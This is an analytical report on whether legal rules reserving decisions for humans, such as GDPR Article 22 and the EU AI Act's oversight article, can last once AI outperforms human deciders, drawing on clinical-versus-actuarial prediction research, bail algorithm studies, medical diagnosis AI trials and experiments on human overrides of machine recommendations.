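# Whether decisions reserved for humans can stay with humans once AI decides better

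## What it means to reserve a decision for humans, and how a reservation can fail

Many laws, treaties and professional rules require a human to make certain decisions, or at least to give the final approval. For example, a physician must sign a prescription and a judge must pass a sentence. For most of history, such rules settled only which human would decide, because nothing else could. Computers changed that, and legislators reacted early. Shany's *From digital rights to international human rights* traces the idea of a right to a human decision to a French data protection law of 1978, which banned basing certain decisions about human conduct solely on automated profiling.

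In this report, a reservation is a rule that requires a human to make, or finally approve, a certain kind of decision. The human decider is the person the rule names. A reservation need not mention computers. A law that lets only physicians prescribe a drug excludes software as well as pharmacists, whether or not its drafters had software in mind. Artificial intelligence (AI) now makes some reserved decisions better than the human deciders do, and the question is whether reservations can last once that happens.

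### Four forms of reservation

Reservations differ in how much they leave to AI, and the strictest keep it out of the decision altogether. The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, adopted such a rule in June 2023. NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) bars scientists who review grant applications from using generative AI to analyse the applications or write critiques.

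A second form lets the machine do the preparatory work but requires human approval before anything happens. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal institutions and sorts automated systems by their likely impact. At the two highest levels, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the directive, a human must make the final decision. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act contains a similar rule for one technology. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, nobody may act on a remote biometric identification, such as a face match, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. (EU or national law may lift the requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work.)

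The rest of Article 14 requires less. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. This lets overseers intervene but doesn't require the system to wait for their approval. The article is also not yet binding. Following amendments in 2026, the high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in an annex to the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

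The third is the ban on solely automated decisions. The best-known example is Article 22 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation or GDPR. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out that many automated decisions fall outside the provision because of the word "solely". According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), lawyers still disagree about whether Article 22 prohibits such decisions outright or only lets the person affected object to them.

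The weakest form is a right to human review afterwards, which Article 22 also contains. Its ban does not apply where the automated decision is necessary for a contract, where the person has explicitly consented, or where EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Under this form, a human reviews an automated decision only if someone asks.

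A single legal text can reserve decisions for humans in several ways. *Amendement n° CL104* (Forteza, 2018), which deputies in the French National Assembly adopted in April 2018, provided that no court decision that involves judging a person's behaviour could be based on automated processing meant to assess their personality. Other decisions with legal or similarly significant effects could draw on such processing, as long as it was not their only basis.

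Many governments have endorsed rules like these. *The right to human decision*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among the endorsers, and estimates that the endorsing governments have jurisdiction over most of the world's population. The paper sorts the proposals into rights to contest an AI decision before a human reviewer, to opt out in favour of a human decider, and to exclude machines entirely from particular kinds of decision. Contesting is review after the decision, and exclusion is the strictest form of reservation. Opting out lets the person affected choose whether a human decides, which is roughly what Article 22 provides if it is only a right to object.

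These endorsements are weaker evidence of commitment than their number suggests, since the paper counts AI ethics guidelines, which seldom bind anyone. But there is also binding law. Shany points to China's 2021 personal information law, which lets people reject significant decisions made by a machine alone, and to an African Union convention that entered into force in June 2023. The Global Privacy Assembly (2025), a forum of data protection authorities, took up a resolution on human oversight of automated decisions with sponsors from Europe, Canada, Korea and Hong Kong. Shany finds, however, that the texts vary in which decisions they cover and how much human involvement they demand, so it is less clear what the endorsers agree on. A more basic difficulty, according to *The right to human decision*, is that the line between a human decision and an AI decision is not always clear, and mixed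 teams of humans and machines will blur it further.

### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers and soldiers say a human is "in the loop" when the machine can't act until the human approves, and "on the loop" when the machine acts unless a human stops it. An air-defence battery has a human in the loop if it waits for an operator's order before firing, and on the loop if it is set to fire on any incoming missile unless the operator cancels. Rules that require approval before action call for a human in the loop, but a human on the loop would satisfy most of Article 14.

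The vocabulary is too coarse to show how much the human contributes. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) borrows a finer one from the theory of computation. It models the whole setup as an oracle machine, a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. Here the outside source is the human. A question to the human counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results, and the mere power to halt the program does not count. This model yields three arrangements.

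In trivial monitoring, the program makes no real queries, and the human can only let it finish or stop it. In endpoint action, the program makes exactly one real query, at the end, and the human's answer is the result. In involved interaction, the program makes more than one real query and processes each answer before making the next. The number of queries need not be limited in advance.

If *f* denotes the human's answers and *g* the results of the whole arrangement, then under trivial monitoring *g* does not depend on *f*. Under endpoint action, the machine turns a case *x* into a question *q(x)*, and the result is *g(x) = f(q(x))*, which computer scientists call a many-one reduction. Under involved interaction, each question may depend on the earlier answers, which makes the arrangement a Turing reduction. Chiodo and colleagues illustrate these arrangements with a route planner, which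 can show the driver one route to accept or reject, show several to choose from, or plan the journey with the driver from the start. They concede that the formal differences can mislead about real people. Twenty yes-or-no questions are formally equivalent to one choice from a list of 1,048,576 routes, but no driver could read that list.

They criticize Articles 22 and 14 for treating human involvement as simple and ignoring these differences. The criticism seems fair, because a person who can only release or hold back a machine's output is in the loop by the usual definition, since nothing happens without them, but contributes nothing to the content of the decision.

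Chiodo and colleagues also sort the failures of such arrangements into five categories: the machine, the workflow (such as too little time or authority), the interface, the human, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws or workplace demands. The human failures include fatigue, lack of courage and automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. They think trivial monitoring is especially prone to these human failures because the person's role is so passive.

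### Three ways to fail

A list of that kind explains how a human misses a bad decision on a given day. The rule that reserves the decision can also fail over years, in three ways. To illustrate all three, suppose that a country's law requires a human loan officer to decide every application for a personal loan. (Real law comes close to this. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that the AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk.) One bank employs twenty loan officers. It then buys a model that predicts repayment better than any of them.

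The first way a reservation can fail is repeal, which here includes narrowing by exceptions. Suppose the banks complain about the cost, and parliament exempts loans under €5,000. Nothing terrible happens, so parliament raises the limit to €50,000, and some years later it deletes the rule. Repeal is the easiest failure to see because it leaves a public record. The United Kingdom has already replaced its version of Article 22 with looser provisions.

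The second is nominal compliance. The law stays the same and the officers keep their jobs, but each file now comes with a score and a recommended answer. An officer has ninety seconds per file. She must write a justification to depart from the recommendation (an override), but need only sign to follow it. She signs two hundred times a day, and the model's output settles who gets a loan. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, described people doing this in three to five seconds per decision to evade legal rules, and called it "quasi-automation". Some newer laws try to rule it out with a test of "meaningful human involvement", the phrase in the UK text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces.

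The third way a reservation can fail is displacement. The law stays in force and the officers do their work conscientiously, spending an hour on each file. But the law does not bind an online lender in another country, which answers applicants within a minute and charges less. Shops also start to offer instalment plans that are not legally loans. As a result, the office makes fewer loans each year, though the rule still governs all of them.

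The three can reinforce one another. A bank that is losing customers abroad has a reason both to cut the time per file from an hour to ninety seconds and to lobby for an exemption. Each step may be easier to take than to reverse. The bank can dismiss fifteen of its twenty officers in a month, but training replacements would take years.

### What counts as survival

A reservation survives if the human's judgment still changes outcomes, and keeping the rule on the books is not enough. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* says the predecessor of the GDPR's Article 22, a provision of the EU's 1995 data protection directive, remained a dead letter. The provision stayed in the law until the GDPR replaced it, so it would count as a success if the only standard were whether the text survived.

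One way to apply the standard to the loan office is to imagine that the model's recommendations took effect without the officer's review. If the same applicants would get the same loans on the same terms, the reservation has failed, even if the officer signs every decision. Counting overrides is a poor substitute for this test, because an officer who follows the model in 98 cases out of 100 may still be deciding if she read all 100 and had good reason to depart from it in two. Another officer might change outcomes by overriding the model at random, without using any judgment. To account for displacement, the comparison must cover all the lending the rule was meant to govern, including any that has moved elsewhere.

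The standard is deliberately narrow, and people could lose the reserved decision while keeping a good deal of power. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and note that one can lose it at a lower level while holding it at a higher one. The bank's directors might choose how much risk to take and which applicants to favour, and leave the model to apply their policy to every file. The directors would be in control by that definition, but the reservation would still have failed, because the law reserved the individual decision. Some lawyers would accept that outcome. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, wants the law to focus less on humans in the loop and instead secure human involvement "before, after, and above the loop".

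### The argument against survival

Parts of the case that reservations cannot last appear across the legal and technical literature, though it has no single standard statement. Together, they make the following argument.

1. AI outperforms the human decider. The AI alone reaches better results than the person alone, on a stated measure and a stated set of cases. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, sees a puzzle here: she finds significant evidence that automation works in high-stakes fields such as health care and transport, and yet the higher the stakes, the stronger the impulse to require a human by law.

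2. Adding the human to the AI no longer helps. If officer and model together beat the model alone, accuracy itself would be a reason to keep the officer. CNIL's *Human supervision, hybrid decisions*, from the French data protection authority, warns that human intervention can make an automated system's results worse, because some people accept its suggestions blindly and others reject them on principle.

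3. No reason other than accuracy justifies the cost. Legislators have offered several such reasons, among them human dignity, accountability and the chance to take part in a decision about oneself. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), the legal scholar Aziz Huq went through the possible justifications for a right to a human decision, found each of them wanting, and proposed a right to better decisions, whether by humans or by machines. Adam-Prassl likewise concludes that the right has failed on every ground offered for it.

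4. Those who keep human deciders lose to those who do not, or come under pressure from courts and insurers to follow the machine. The bank with twenty officers has higher costs and more bad loans than its automated rival. In fields where mistakes lead to lawsuits, a professional who overrides a better machine and turns out to be wrong has a great deal to explain.

5. The humans lose the skill to decide. Officers who have spent ten years signing recommendations grow worse at reading an applicant's accounts, and new recruits never learn. Their overrides then do more harm, and a return to human decisions becomes more expensive with every year that passes.

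6. No legal form withstands this. A legislature can amend an ordinary statute. Entrenchment, which means making a rule harder to change by putting it in a constitution or a treaty, slows repeal, but officials can comply with a constitution in name only, and activity can move to states that never signed the treaty. Voters may not defend the rule either: The Regulatory Review suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may give way in time to calls for AI to make them.

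If all six hold, every reservation of a decision that AI makes better than humans will end in repeal, nominal compliance or displacement. A single lasting counterexample would refute this version of the argument. A weaker version, in which most reservations end but a few last for particular reasons, is harder to refute and probably closer to what a careful proponent would defend.

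## What it means for a machine to decide better: clinical judgment against actuarial prediction

The first premise of the argument that reserved decisions cannot stay with humans is that AI decides better than people do. Psychologists tested a version of that claim decades before anyone built a useful AI, and the procedures that beat the experts were often simple enough to work through with pencil and paper.

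Clinical judgment and actuarial prediction are two ways of combining the facts of a case. In clinical judgment, an expert weighs the facts in her head. In actuarial prediction, a fixed formula, table or program combines them, so the same facts always give the same answer. The dispute is about how to combine the facts, and both methods can use facts that only a skilled person could supply, such as a nurse's note that a patient seems withdrawn.

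### Seventy years of comparisons

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the earliest comparison to 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 parolees from Illinois prisons. He listed 21 facts about each, such as age and number of previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists who also made predictions were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

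In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts' predictions with those of a statistical formula. The formula did at least as well as the experts in essentially all of them. In one study, from 1943, college counsellors predicted new students' grades after reading an eight-page personal record, seeing a range of test scores and interviewing each student. A formula that used only school grades and one aptitude test predicted women's grades as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

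*Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) draws on nearly a hundred comparisons of the two methods. According to the paper, a fair comparison gives both methods the same data and tests the formula on new cases, because a formula tested on the cases used to build it will look more accurate than it is.

The most cited summary is a meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, which pooled 136 studies of health and human behaviour. Mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the analysis, mechanical methods were substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies and clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In an earlier account of the same data, Grove and Meehl counted a difference as real if it was at least roughly as large as the gap between being right 50% of the time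 and 60% of the time. By that standard, mechanical methods did better in 64 studies, clinicians did better in 8, and 64 were ties.

*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir et al., 2006) reviewed 67 studies, all of mental health practitioners. Statistical methods were modestly more accurate overall than the practitioners, and the size of their advantage varied with the kind of prediction and the information available. In the most rigorous subset of studies, statistical methods increased accuracy by 13%.

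These results are very consistent but less dramatic than their reputation. Nearly half the studies in the larger meta-analysis were ties. Meehl and his colleagues argued that a tie should count for the formula because a formula is usually cheaper. That is reasonable for a hospital manager, but a tie isn't outperformance in the sense used here, since the results are no better. The comparisons often favored the humans, though. In most of the 136 studies the clinicians had all the information the formula had and more, and the formula never had more than they did. Experience and years of training made little or no difference. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas where clinicians excel, but the eight studies in which clinicians did better had nothing obvious in common.

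### Why formulas win

People give facts the wrong weights, and they apply those weights inconsistently. The lens model, which grew out of the psychologist Egon Brunswik's work in the 1950s, separates these two faults.

Return to the bank from the previous section, and suppose that a loan officer rates several hundred applicants after seeing their income, debts and years in their job. The bank lends to all of them and records how much each repays. A statistician then fits two linear formulas to the same three facts. One predicts repayment and the other predicts the officer's ratings. The lens model equation gives the officer's accuracy:

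*r* = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

Here *r* is the correlation between her ratings and actual repayment. *R*ₑ measures how well the best linear formula predicts repayment, and so how predictable applicants are. *R*ₛ measures how well the formula fitted to the officer reproduces her ratings, and it is high if she treats similar files alike. *G* is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, which shows whether her weights are about right. *C* is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained, and it is positive if the officer picks up something useful that the formulas leave out.

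With *R*ₑ = 0.7, *G* = 0.9, *R*ₛ = 0.8 and *C* = 0, the officer's weights are good and she is fairly consistent, but she adds nothing beyond the three facts. Her accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.50. If the bank has a computer apply her weights without variation, *R*ₛ rises to 1 and accuracy becomes 0.63. The best formula reaches 0.70, so nearly two-thirds of her shortfall comes from inconsistency and the rest from imperfect weights. To match the best formula through insight alone, she would need a *C* of about 0.46, so her departures from her own pattern would have to correlate quite closely with the formula's errors.

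The psychologist Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then fitted a formula to each clinician's ratings, without using the true diagnoses. Grove and Meehl report that these formulas predicted the diagnoses better than the clinicians they imitated. The gain was small, but fifteen studies on various tasks have replicated it.

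Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan found in 1974 that formulas with randomly chosen weights did about as well as models of an expert's judgments, provided that each fact counted in the right direction. Much of the benefit of such models therefore seems to come from choosing relevant facts and treating them the same way every time, rather than from distilling the expert's wisdom. People can still choose the facts, but they are poor at treating them consistently.

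### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known objection. A formula predicts with probability 0.84 that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but then someone learns that he has broken his leg and is in a hip cast. Anyone sensible would ignore the formula. A broken leg is too rare for the formula to include, but many different rare facts together might affect a good share of cases. This is also the most natural defence of reserving a decision for a human, who is there for the cases that the machine's designers did not foresee.

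Grove and Meehl answer with an example in which a clinician and a formula each make 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and disagree on 200. Their accuracy is identical on the 800 cases where they agree, and exactly one of them is right in each of the other 200. The clinician would beat the formula overall if she were right in more than 100 of those. In the studies, clinicians generally don't beat the formula, so their departures from it must on balance be mistakes. They remember only the errors they would have prevented, not the ones they would have introduced.

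The argument is valid, but as Grove and Meehl concede, it concerns all disagreements together. Many disagreements involve no special fact and arise only because the clinician weighs the ordinary facts inconsistently. Suppose that 20 of the 200 disagreements are genuine broken legs and she is right in 18 of them, but she is right in only 72 of the other 180. She is then right in 90 cases and the formula in 110. If she had departed from the formula only in those 20 cases, she would have been right in 126, beating it by 16. Grove and Meehl call whether clinicians can beat the formula this way an important research question, and they knew of no study that addressed it. Their provisional advice was to follow the formula and set a high threshold for exceptions.

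Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions to it. They describe a study of the diagnosis of progressive brain dysfunction in which a formula was right in 83% of new cases, inexperienced clinicians in 63% and experienced clinicians in 58%. After seeing the formula's conclusions, the inexperienced clinicians were right in 68% of cases and the experienced ones in 75%. Both groups would have done better by copying the formula every time. The next section considers whether this holds for people working with modern AI.

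Meehl's formula had a fixed list of inputs, so it could not account for a hip cast. A language model that reads the whole file can, if somebody wrote the cast down. The human still has an advantage, though a narrower one than Meehl had in mind, because some facts never reach the file, such as what a doctor notices on entering the room.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

The loan example assumed that the bank lends to everyone. Real banks turn people down, and an applicant without a loan neither repays nor defaults. The human's decision therefore determines which outcomes can be observed, which computer scientists call the selective labels problem. This makes it harder to show that a machine would decide better, because the machine is trained and tested on cases that humans approved.

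Bail is the standard example. In many American courts, a judge decides soon after arrest whether a defendant goes home or waits for trial in jail. Suppose a judge releases most young men with short criminal records but jails those who behave menacingly in court, and the files don't record that behavior. An algorithm trained on the released men will learn that young men with short records are safe, and will recommend releasing the menacing ones too. Nobody can check how those men would have behaved if released, because they were in jail.

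Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, using several hundred thousand cases from New York City. They could check the outcome when the algorithm would have jailed somebody whom the judge released, but not when it would have released somebody whom the judge jailed. They also used the fact that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants.

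Suppose, for example, that lenient judges release 90 defendants in 100 and strict judges release 80. If the algorithm jails the ten it ranks as riskiest among the lenient judges' 90, the remaining 80 all have known outcomes and can be compared with the strict judges' 80. The algorithm did better in comparisons of this kind. Strict judges jailed extra defendants from across the range of predicted risk, not just the riskiest of those whom lenient judges would have released.

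The algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same share of defendants as the judges, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. These figures rely on estimates, drawn from released defendants with similar files, of how jailed defendants would have behaved, so they are less secure than the direct comparison of lenient and strict judges. The clearest sign that judges misjudge risk doesn't depend on such estimates. Judges released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to come back to court.

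Kleinberg and colleagues also repeated Goldberg's exercise on a much larger scale. They trained a model to predict judges' decisions, and ranking defendants by its predictions gave better results than the judges' actual decisions. Judges see things that the file omits, such as demeanour and who has come to support the defendant. If they used this information well, a model that predicted their decisions from the files alone should have done worse than they did. In bail, at least, the extra information appears to add mostly noise.

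These results come from a simulation on past cases, and "crime" in the headline figures mainly means failing to appear in court. The figures use this measure because New York law required judges to consider only that risk. A judge who also considered violence, or a defendant's children, would look worse on this measure than she was.

### Diagnosis in 2026

Medical records have a similar gap because they contain only the results of tests that a doctor ordered. If an AI asks for a scan that no doctor ordered, there is no result to give it. Most evaluations of medical AI avoided this problem by giving the AI a complete summary of the case and asking for a diagnosis.

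Microsoft's study in *Science*, which the company presented in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026), requires the AI to ask for the information it needs. An earlier paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describes the benchmark, which uses 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI starts with a short abstract. A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the rest of the file and reveals a finding only in answer to a specific question. If the doctor or AI requests a test that the real patient never had, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result, which makes the case partly fictional.

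Microsoft's system has a language model play a panel of physicians. *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (Lapid, 2026) reports that the system first chooses what to ask about the patient's history, then orders tests based on the answers and revises its hypotheses as results arrive.

Microsoft's AI diagnostic system correctly diagnosed 83% of the difficult cases, while physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. A cheaper configuration of the system scored 81% on the difficult cases.

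This meets the definition of outperformance, and by a far larger margin than most of the older studies found. The emergency cases are stronger evidence than the journal cases, which are published because they are baffling. A general physician who met one of those in practice would call a specialist, but the study compared the system only with individual physicians and included no specialist teams. The test was also easier than clinical practice in one respect, because Microsoft's cases open with a short summary written by somebody with medical training. Dominic King of Microsoft criticised older tests for the same feature, saying that "no patient ever came to see me with a nice summary", as Lapid quotes him.

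In a study published in *Science* in April 2026, researchers from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave an OpenAI reasoning model the records of 76 real emergency patients. They graded its diagnoses at three points between triage and hospital admission, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model was right or close to right in 67% of cases, against 55% for physicians. That is a difference of about nine patients. TechSpot adds that the model received no images, sounds or nonverbal cues. This probably makes its result more impressive, but it probably also means the test left out the part of the work where doctors are strongest.

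Google's medical model AMIE also beat unassisted clinicians on more than 300 of the journal's difficult cases. NEJM Clinician notes that AMIE saw only the history of the illness, while the clinicians also saw test results. In the older studies, too, the humans often had more information and still did no better. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* compares an autonomous agent called MIRA with ten physicians, from a newly licensed resident to a specialist with fifteen years of practice. MIRA and the physicians worked on recorded hospital cases, and the researchers used the hospital's own diagnoses and treatments as the reference.

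None of these studies let an AI make decisions about current patients on its own. Randomised trials in working clinics generally test a clinician who has an AI's help, as in the Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening. One reason is that researchers can hardly run a trial comparing an AI alone with a clinician as long as the law requires a clinician to decide. Microsoft plans a partial substitute for such a trial with Beth Israel Deaconess. Patients will talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations, though EconoTimes reports no start date.

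The first premise, then, looks well supported for diagnosis from a written record. Extending it to the whole of a doctor's decision is reasonable, but nobody has tested that properly.

### What a better score leaves open

A machine can be better on one measure and poor on another. In 2025, researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, ran 21 language models on 29 standard cases. All of them reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. But every model failed more than 80% of the time at differential diagnosis, which means listing the conditions that could explain the symptoms before the test results are in, according to HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis*. Newer models may well do better. The general problem is that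 a final diagnosis is easy to score, while much of the harm in an emergency department comes from failing to consider a rare and deadly cause early enough. *A safety-oriented hypothetico-deductive framework* (2026) therefore argues that developers should design diagnostic AI around the conditions a doctor must not miss, rather than accuracy alone.

Choosing the wrong target can also do harm that accuracy scores don't measure. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined software that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. The software accurately predicted future medical costs, but hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so it ranked Black patients as less needy than they were. More accurate cost predictions would not have helped. Someone has to decide what the machine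 should predict, and evidence that it predicts better than a person cannot settle that choice. People can choose the target once, in advance, so this doesn't mean that a human must decide each case.

Cases unlike the past are a problem for any method that learns from experience, including, as Grove and Meehl point out, human judgment. A clinician who trained twenty years ago in another city also relies on an outdated formula, and nobody has checked it. They thought a formula that clearly outperformed clinicians was unlikely to lose its whole advantage in a new clinic, which was perhaps too confident. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested a commercial warning system at a Michigan hospital. It missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection,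 and performed well below what the developer had reported. A hospital can discover this by recording how often the system's predictions are right, as Grove and Meehl recommended, but only after the system has been running for a while. In a sudden change, such as a new epidemic, people may adapt faster than a model trained on last year's patients, or they may just make more varied mistakes.

Deliberate manipulation is different because the change is meant to fool the machine. Finlayson and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, showed that changes to a medical image too small for a person to notice could reverse a model's diagnosis, and pointed out that billing for treatment gives people a motive to try. Manipulation can also be less technical. Some lenders score borrowers by how they use their phones, and a borrower who learns the rule can change their calls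 to get a better score. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, ran a field experiment in Kenya and found that decision rules designed to account for manipulation did better than standard ones once people knew how the rules worked. Flattery and forged documents can sway human deciders too, but a trick that fools a model works at every branch that uses it, while loan officers may not all fall for the same one. Tests on old files cannot measure this weakness, because the people in those files had no reason to fool a model that did not yet exist.

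## Whether a human who can overrule a better machine helps or harms

A loan officer who is worse than the bank's model overall can still be useful if she catches some of its mistakes. Most rules that put a human in the loop rely on this. The second premise of the argument against survival, however, is that the human no longer improves on the machine's results. Whether that is true depends on which recommendations people override.

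### When an override helps

Suppose each case has two possible answers, and one of them is right. An override then swaps one answer for the other, so it corrects the machine if the machine was wrong and creates an error if the machine was right. If the officer overrides *n* cases and the machine was wrong in a share *p* of them, the number of correct decisions changes by

*np* − *n*(1 − *p*) = *n*(2*p* − 1)

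In a yes-or-no decision, overrides raise accuracy only if the machine is wrong in more than half of the cases overridden.

The better the machine, the harder it is for a human to improve on its decisions by overruling it. If a bank's AI is right in 95% of 1,000 cases, it makes 50 errors. An officer who overrides 60 cases helps only if more than 30 of them are errors, so she must find over three-fifths of the AI's errors. If she chose the 60 cases at random, she would expect to correct three decisions and spoil 57. If the bank then buys a model that is right in 99% of cases, it makes only 10 errors. Even if her 60 overrides include all 10, she spoils 50 correct decisions, for a net loss of 40. An officer whose overrides used to help can therefore start doing harm when the model improves, even if her habits stay the same.

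If a person overrode the model every time she disagreed with it, the pair would be only as accurate as she is alone. To do better, she has to save her overrides for cases like Meehl's broken leg, where she knows a decisive fact the model lacks. Diagnosis is harder still, because there are many possible answers and an override can replace one wrong answer with another.

### What people do with the power to override

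*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that each measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems studied, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, the pairs did 0.64 standard deviations better than humans alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

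That average combines two opposite results. When the human was better alone, the pair outperformed both, beating the human by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better alone, the pair did worse than the AI by 0.54. Two tasks from a single set of experiments illustrate the difference. Both used the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. In sorting pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time and the pair 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right only 55% of the time and the pair 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the machine. If so, people are worst at choosing when to overrule the machine in the cases that matter here, where it outperforms them.

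Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference. But the results varied widely between experiments, and many participants were crowdworkers or students with little at stake.

Judges are a better test of professional discretion. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. A simple points-based algorithm recommended release or detention, and the judges overruled it in 18% of cases, including more than half of those in which it recommended detention.

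A lenient judge might override often just because she wants to release more people, so the study compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. Any remaining difference reflects how well the judge ranks defendants by risk. As in the New York study, the researchers had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. On average, the judges' discretion raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

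The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so Angelova and colleagues attribute these judges' success to information the algorithm did not use. In a survey, these judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the less successful judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

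A court would struggle to let only its best judges override the machine and bind the rest, because the estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably, even with more than three years of records. Experience didn't distinguish them either, although the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. A law that reserves bail decisions for judges therefore leaves those decisions to all of them, and on this evidence they make the results worse as a group.

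Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, looked more closely at how experts go wrong. They paid 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history, and compared their readings with the combined opinion of five senior chest radiologists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, while seeing the clinical history improved it slightly. Seeing the AI's predictions made radiologists more accurate when the AI predicted with confidence that a disease was absent, and less accurate when its prediction was uncertain.

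The researchers modelled how a radiologist combines the two sources of evidence:

log odds of disease = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (radiologist's own evidence)

A radiologist who used both correctly would have *b* = *d* = 1, provided that the AI's evidence counts only what it adds to her own. The best-fitting model put *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.88, so AI evidence that would by itself multiply the odds of disease by 16 multiplied them by only about two. The radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. If a radiologist notices a faint shadow and the AI flags the same shadow, she has learned less than she thinks. Counting the same evidence twice can leave her worse off than if she had never seen the prediction, whereas underweighting the AI's advice would only have wasted some of its value.

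### Doctors working with language models

Newer AI has not removed the problem. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (June 2026), Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues gave difficult kidney cases to 97 clinicians, most of them French kidney specialists. The clinicians' top three diagnoses included the correct one in 37.2% of cases without AI and 57.5% with suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5 alone had the correct diagnosis in its top three in 77.1% of cases.

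The clinicians in the AI group answered each case before seeing the suggestion, so the trial shows where the 20 points were lost. In 178 cases the clinician was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The clinician accepted the correction in 85 cases but not in the other 93. Bad advice turned only one of 69 initially correct answers into a wrong one. These doctors rejected too much good advice. The opposite fault, automation bias, may be the greater danger in daily practice.

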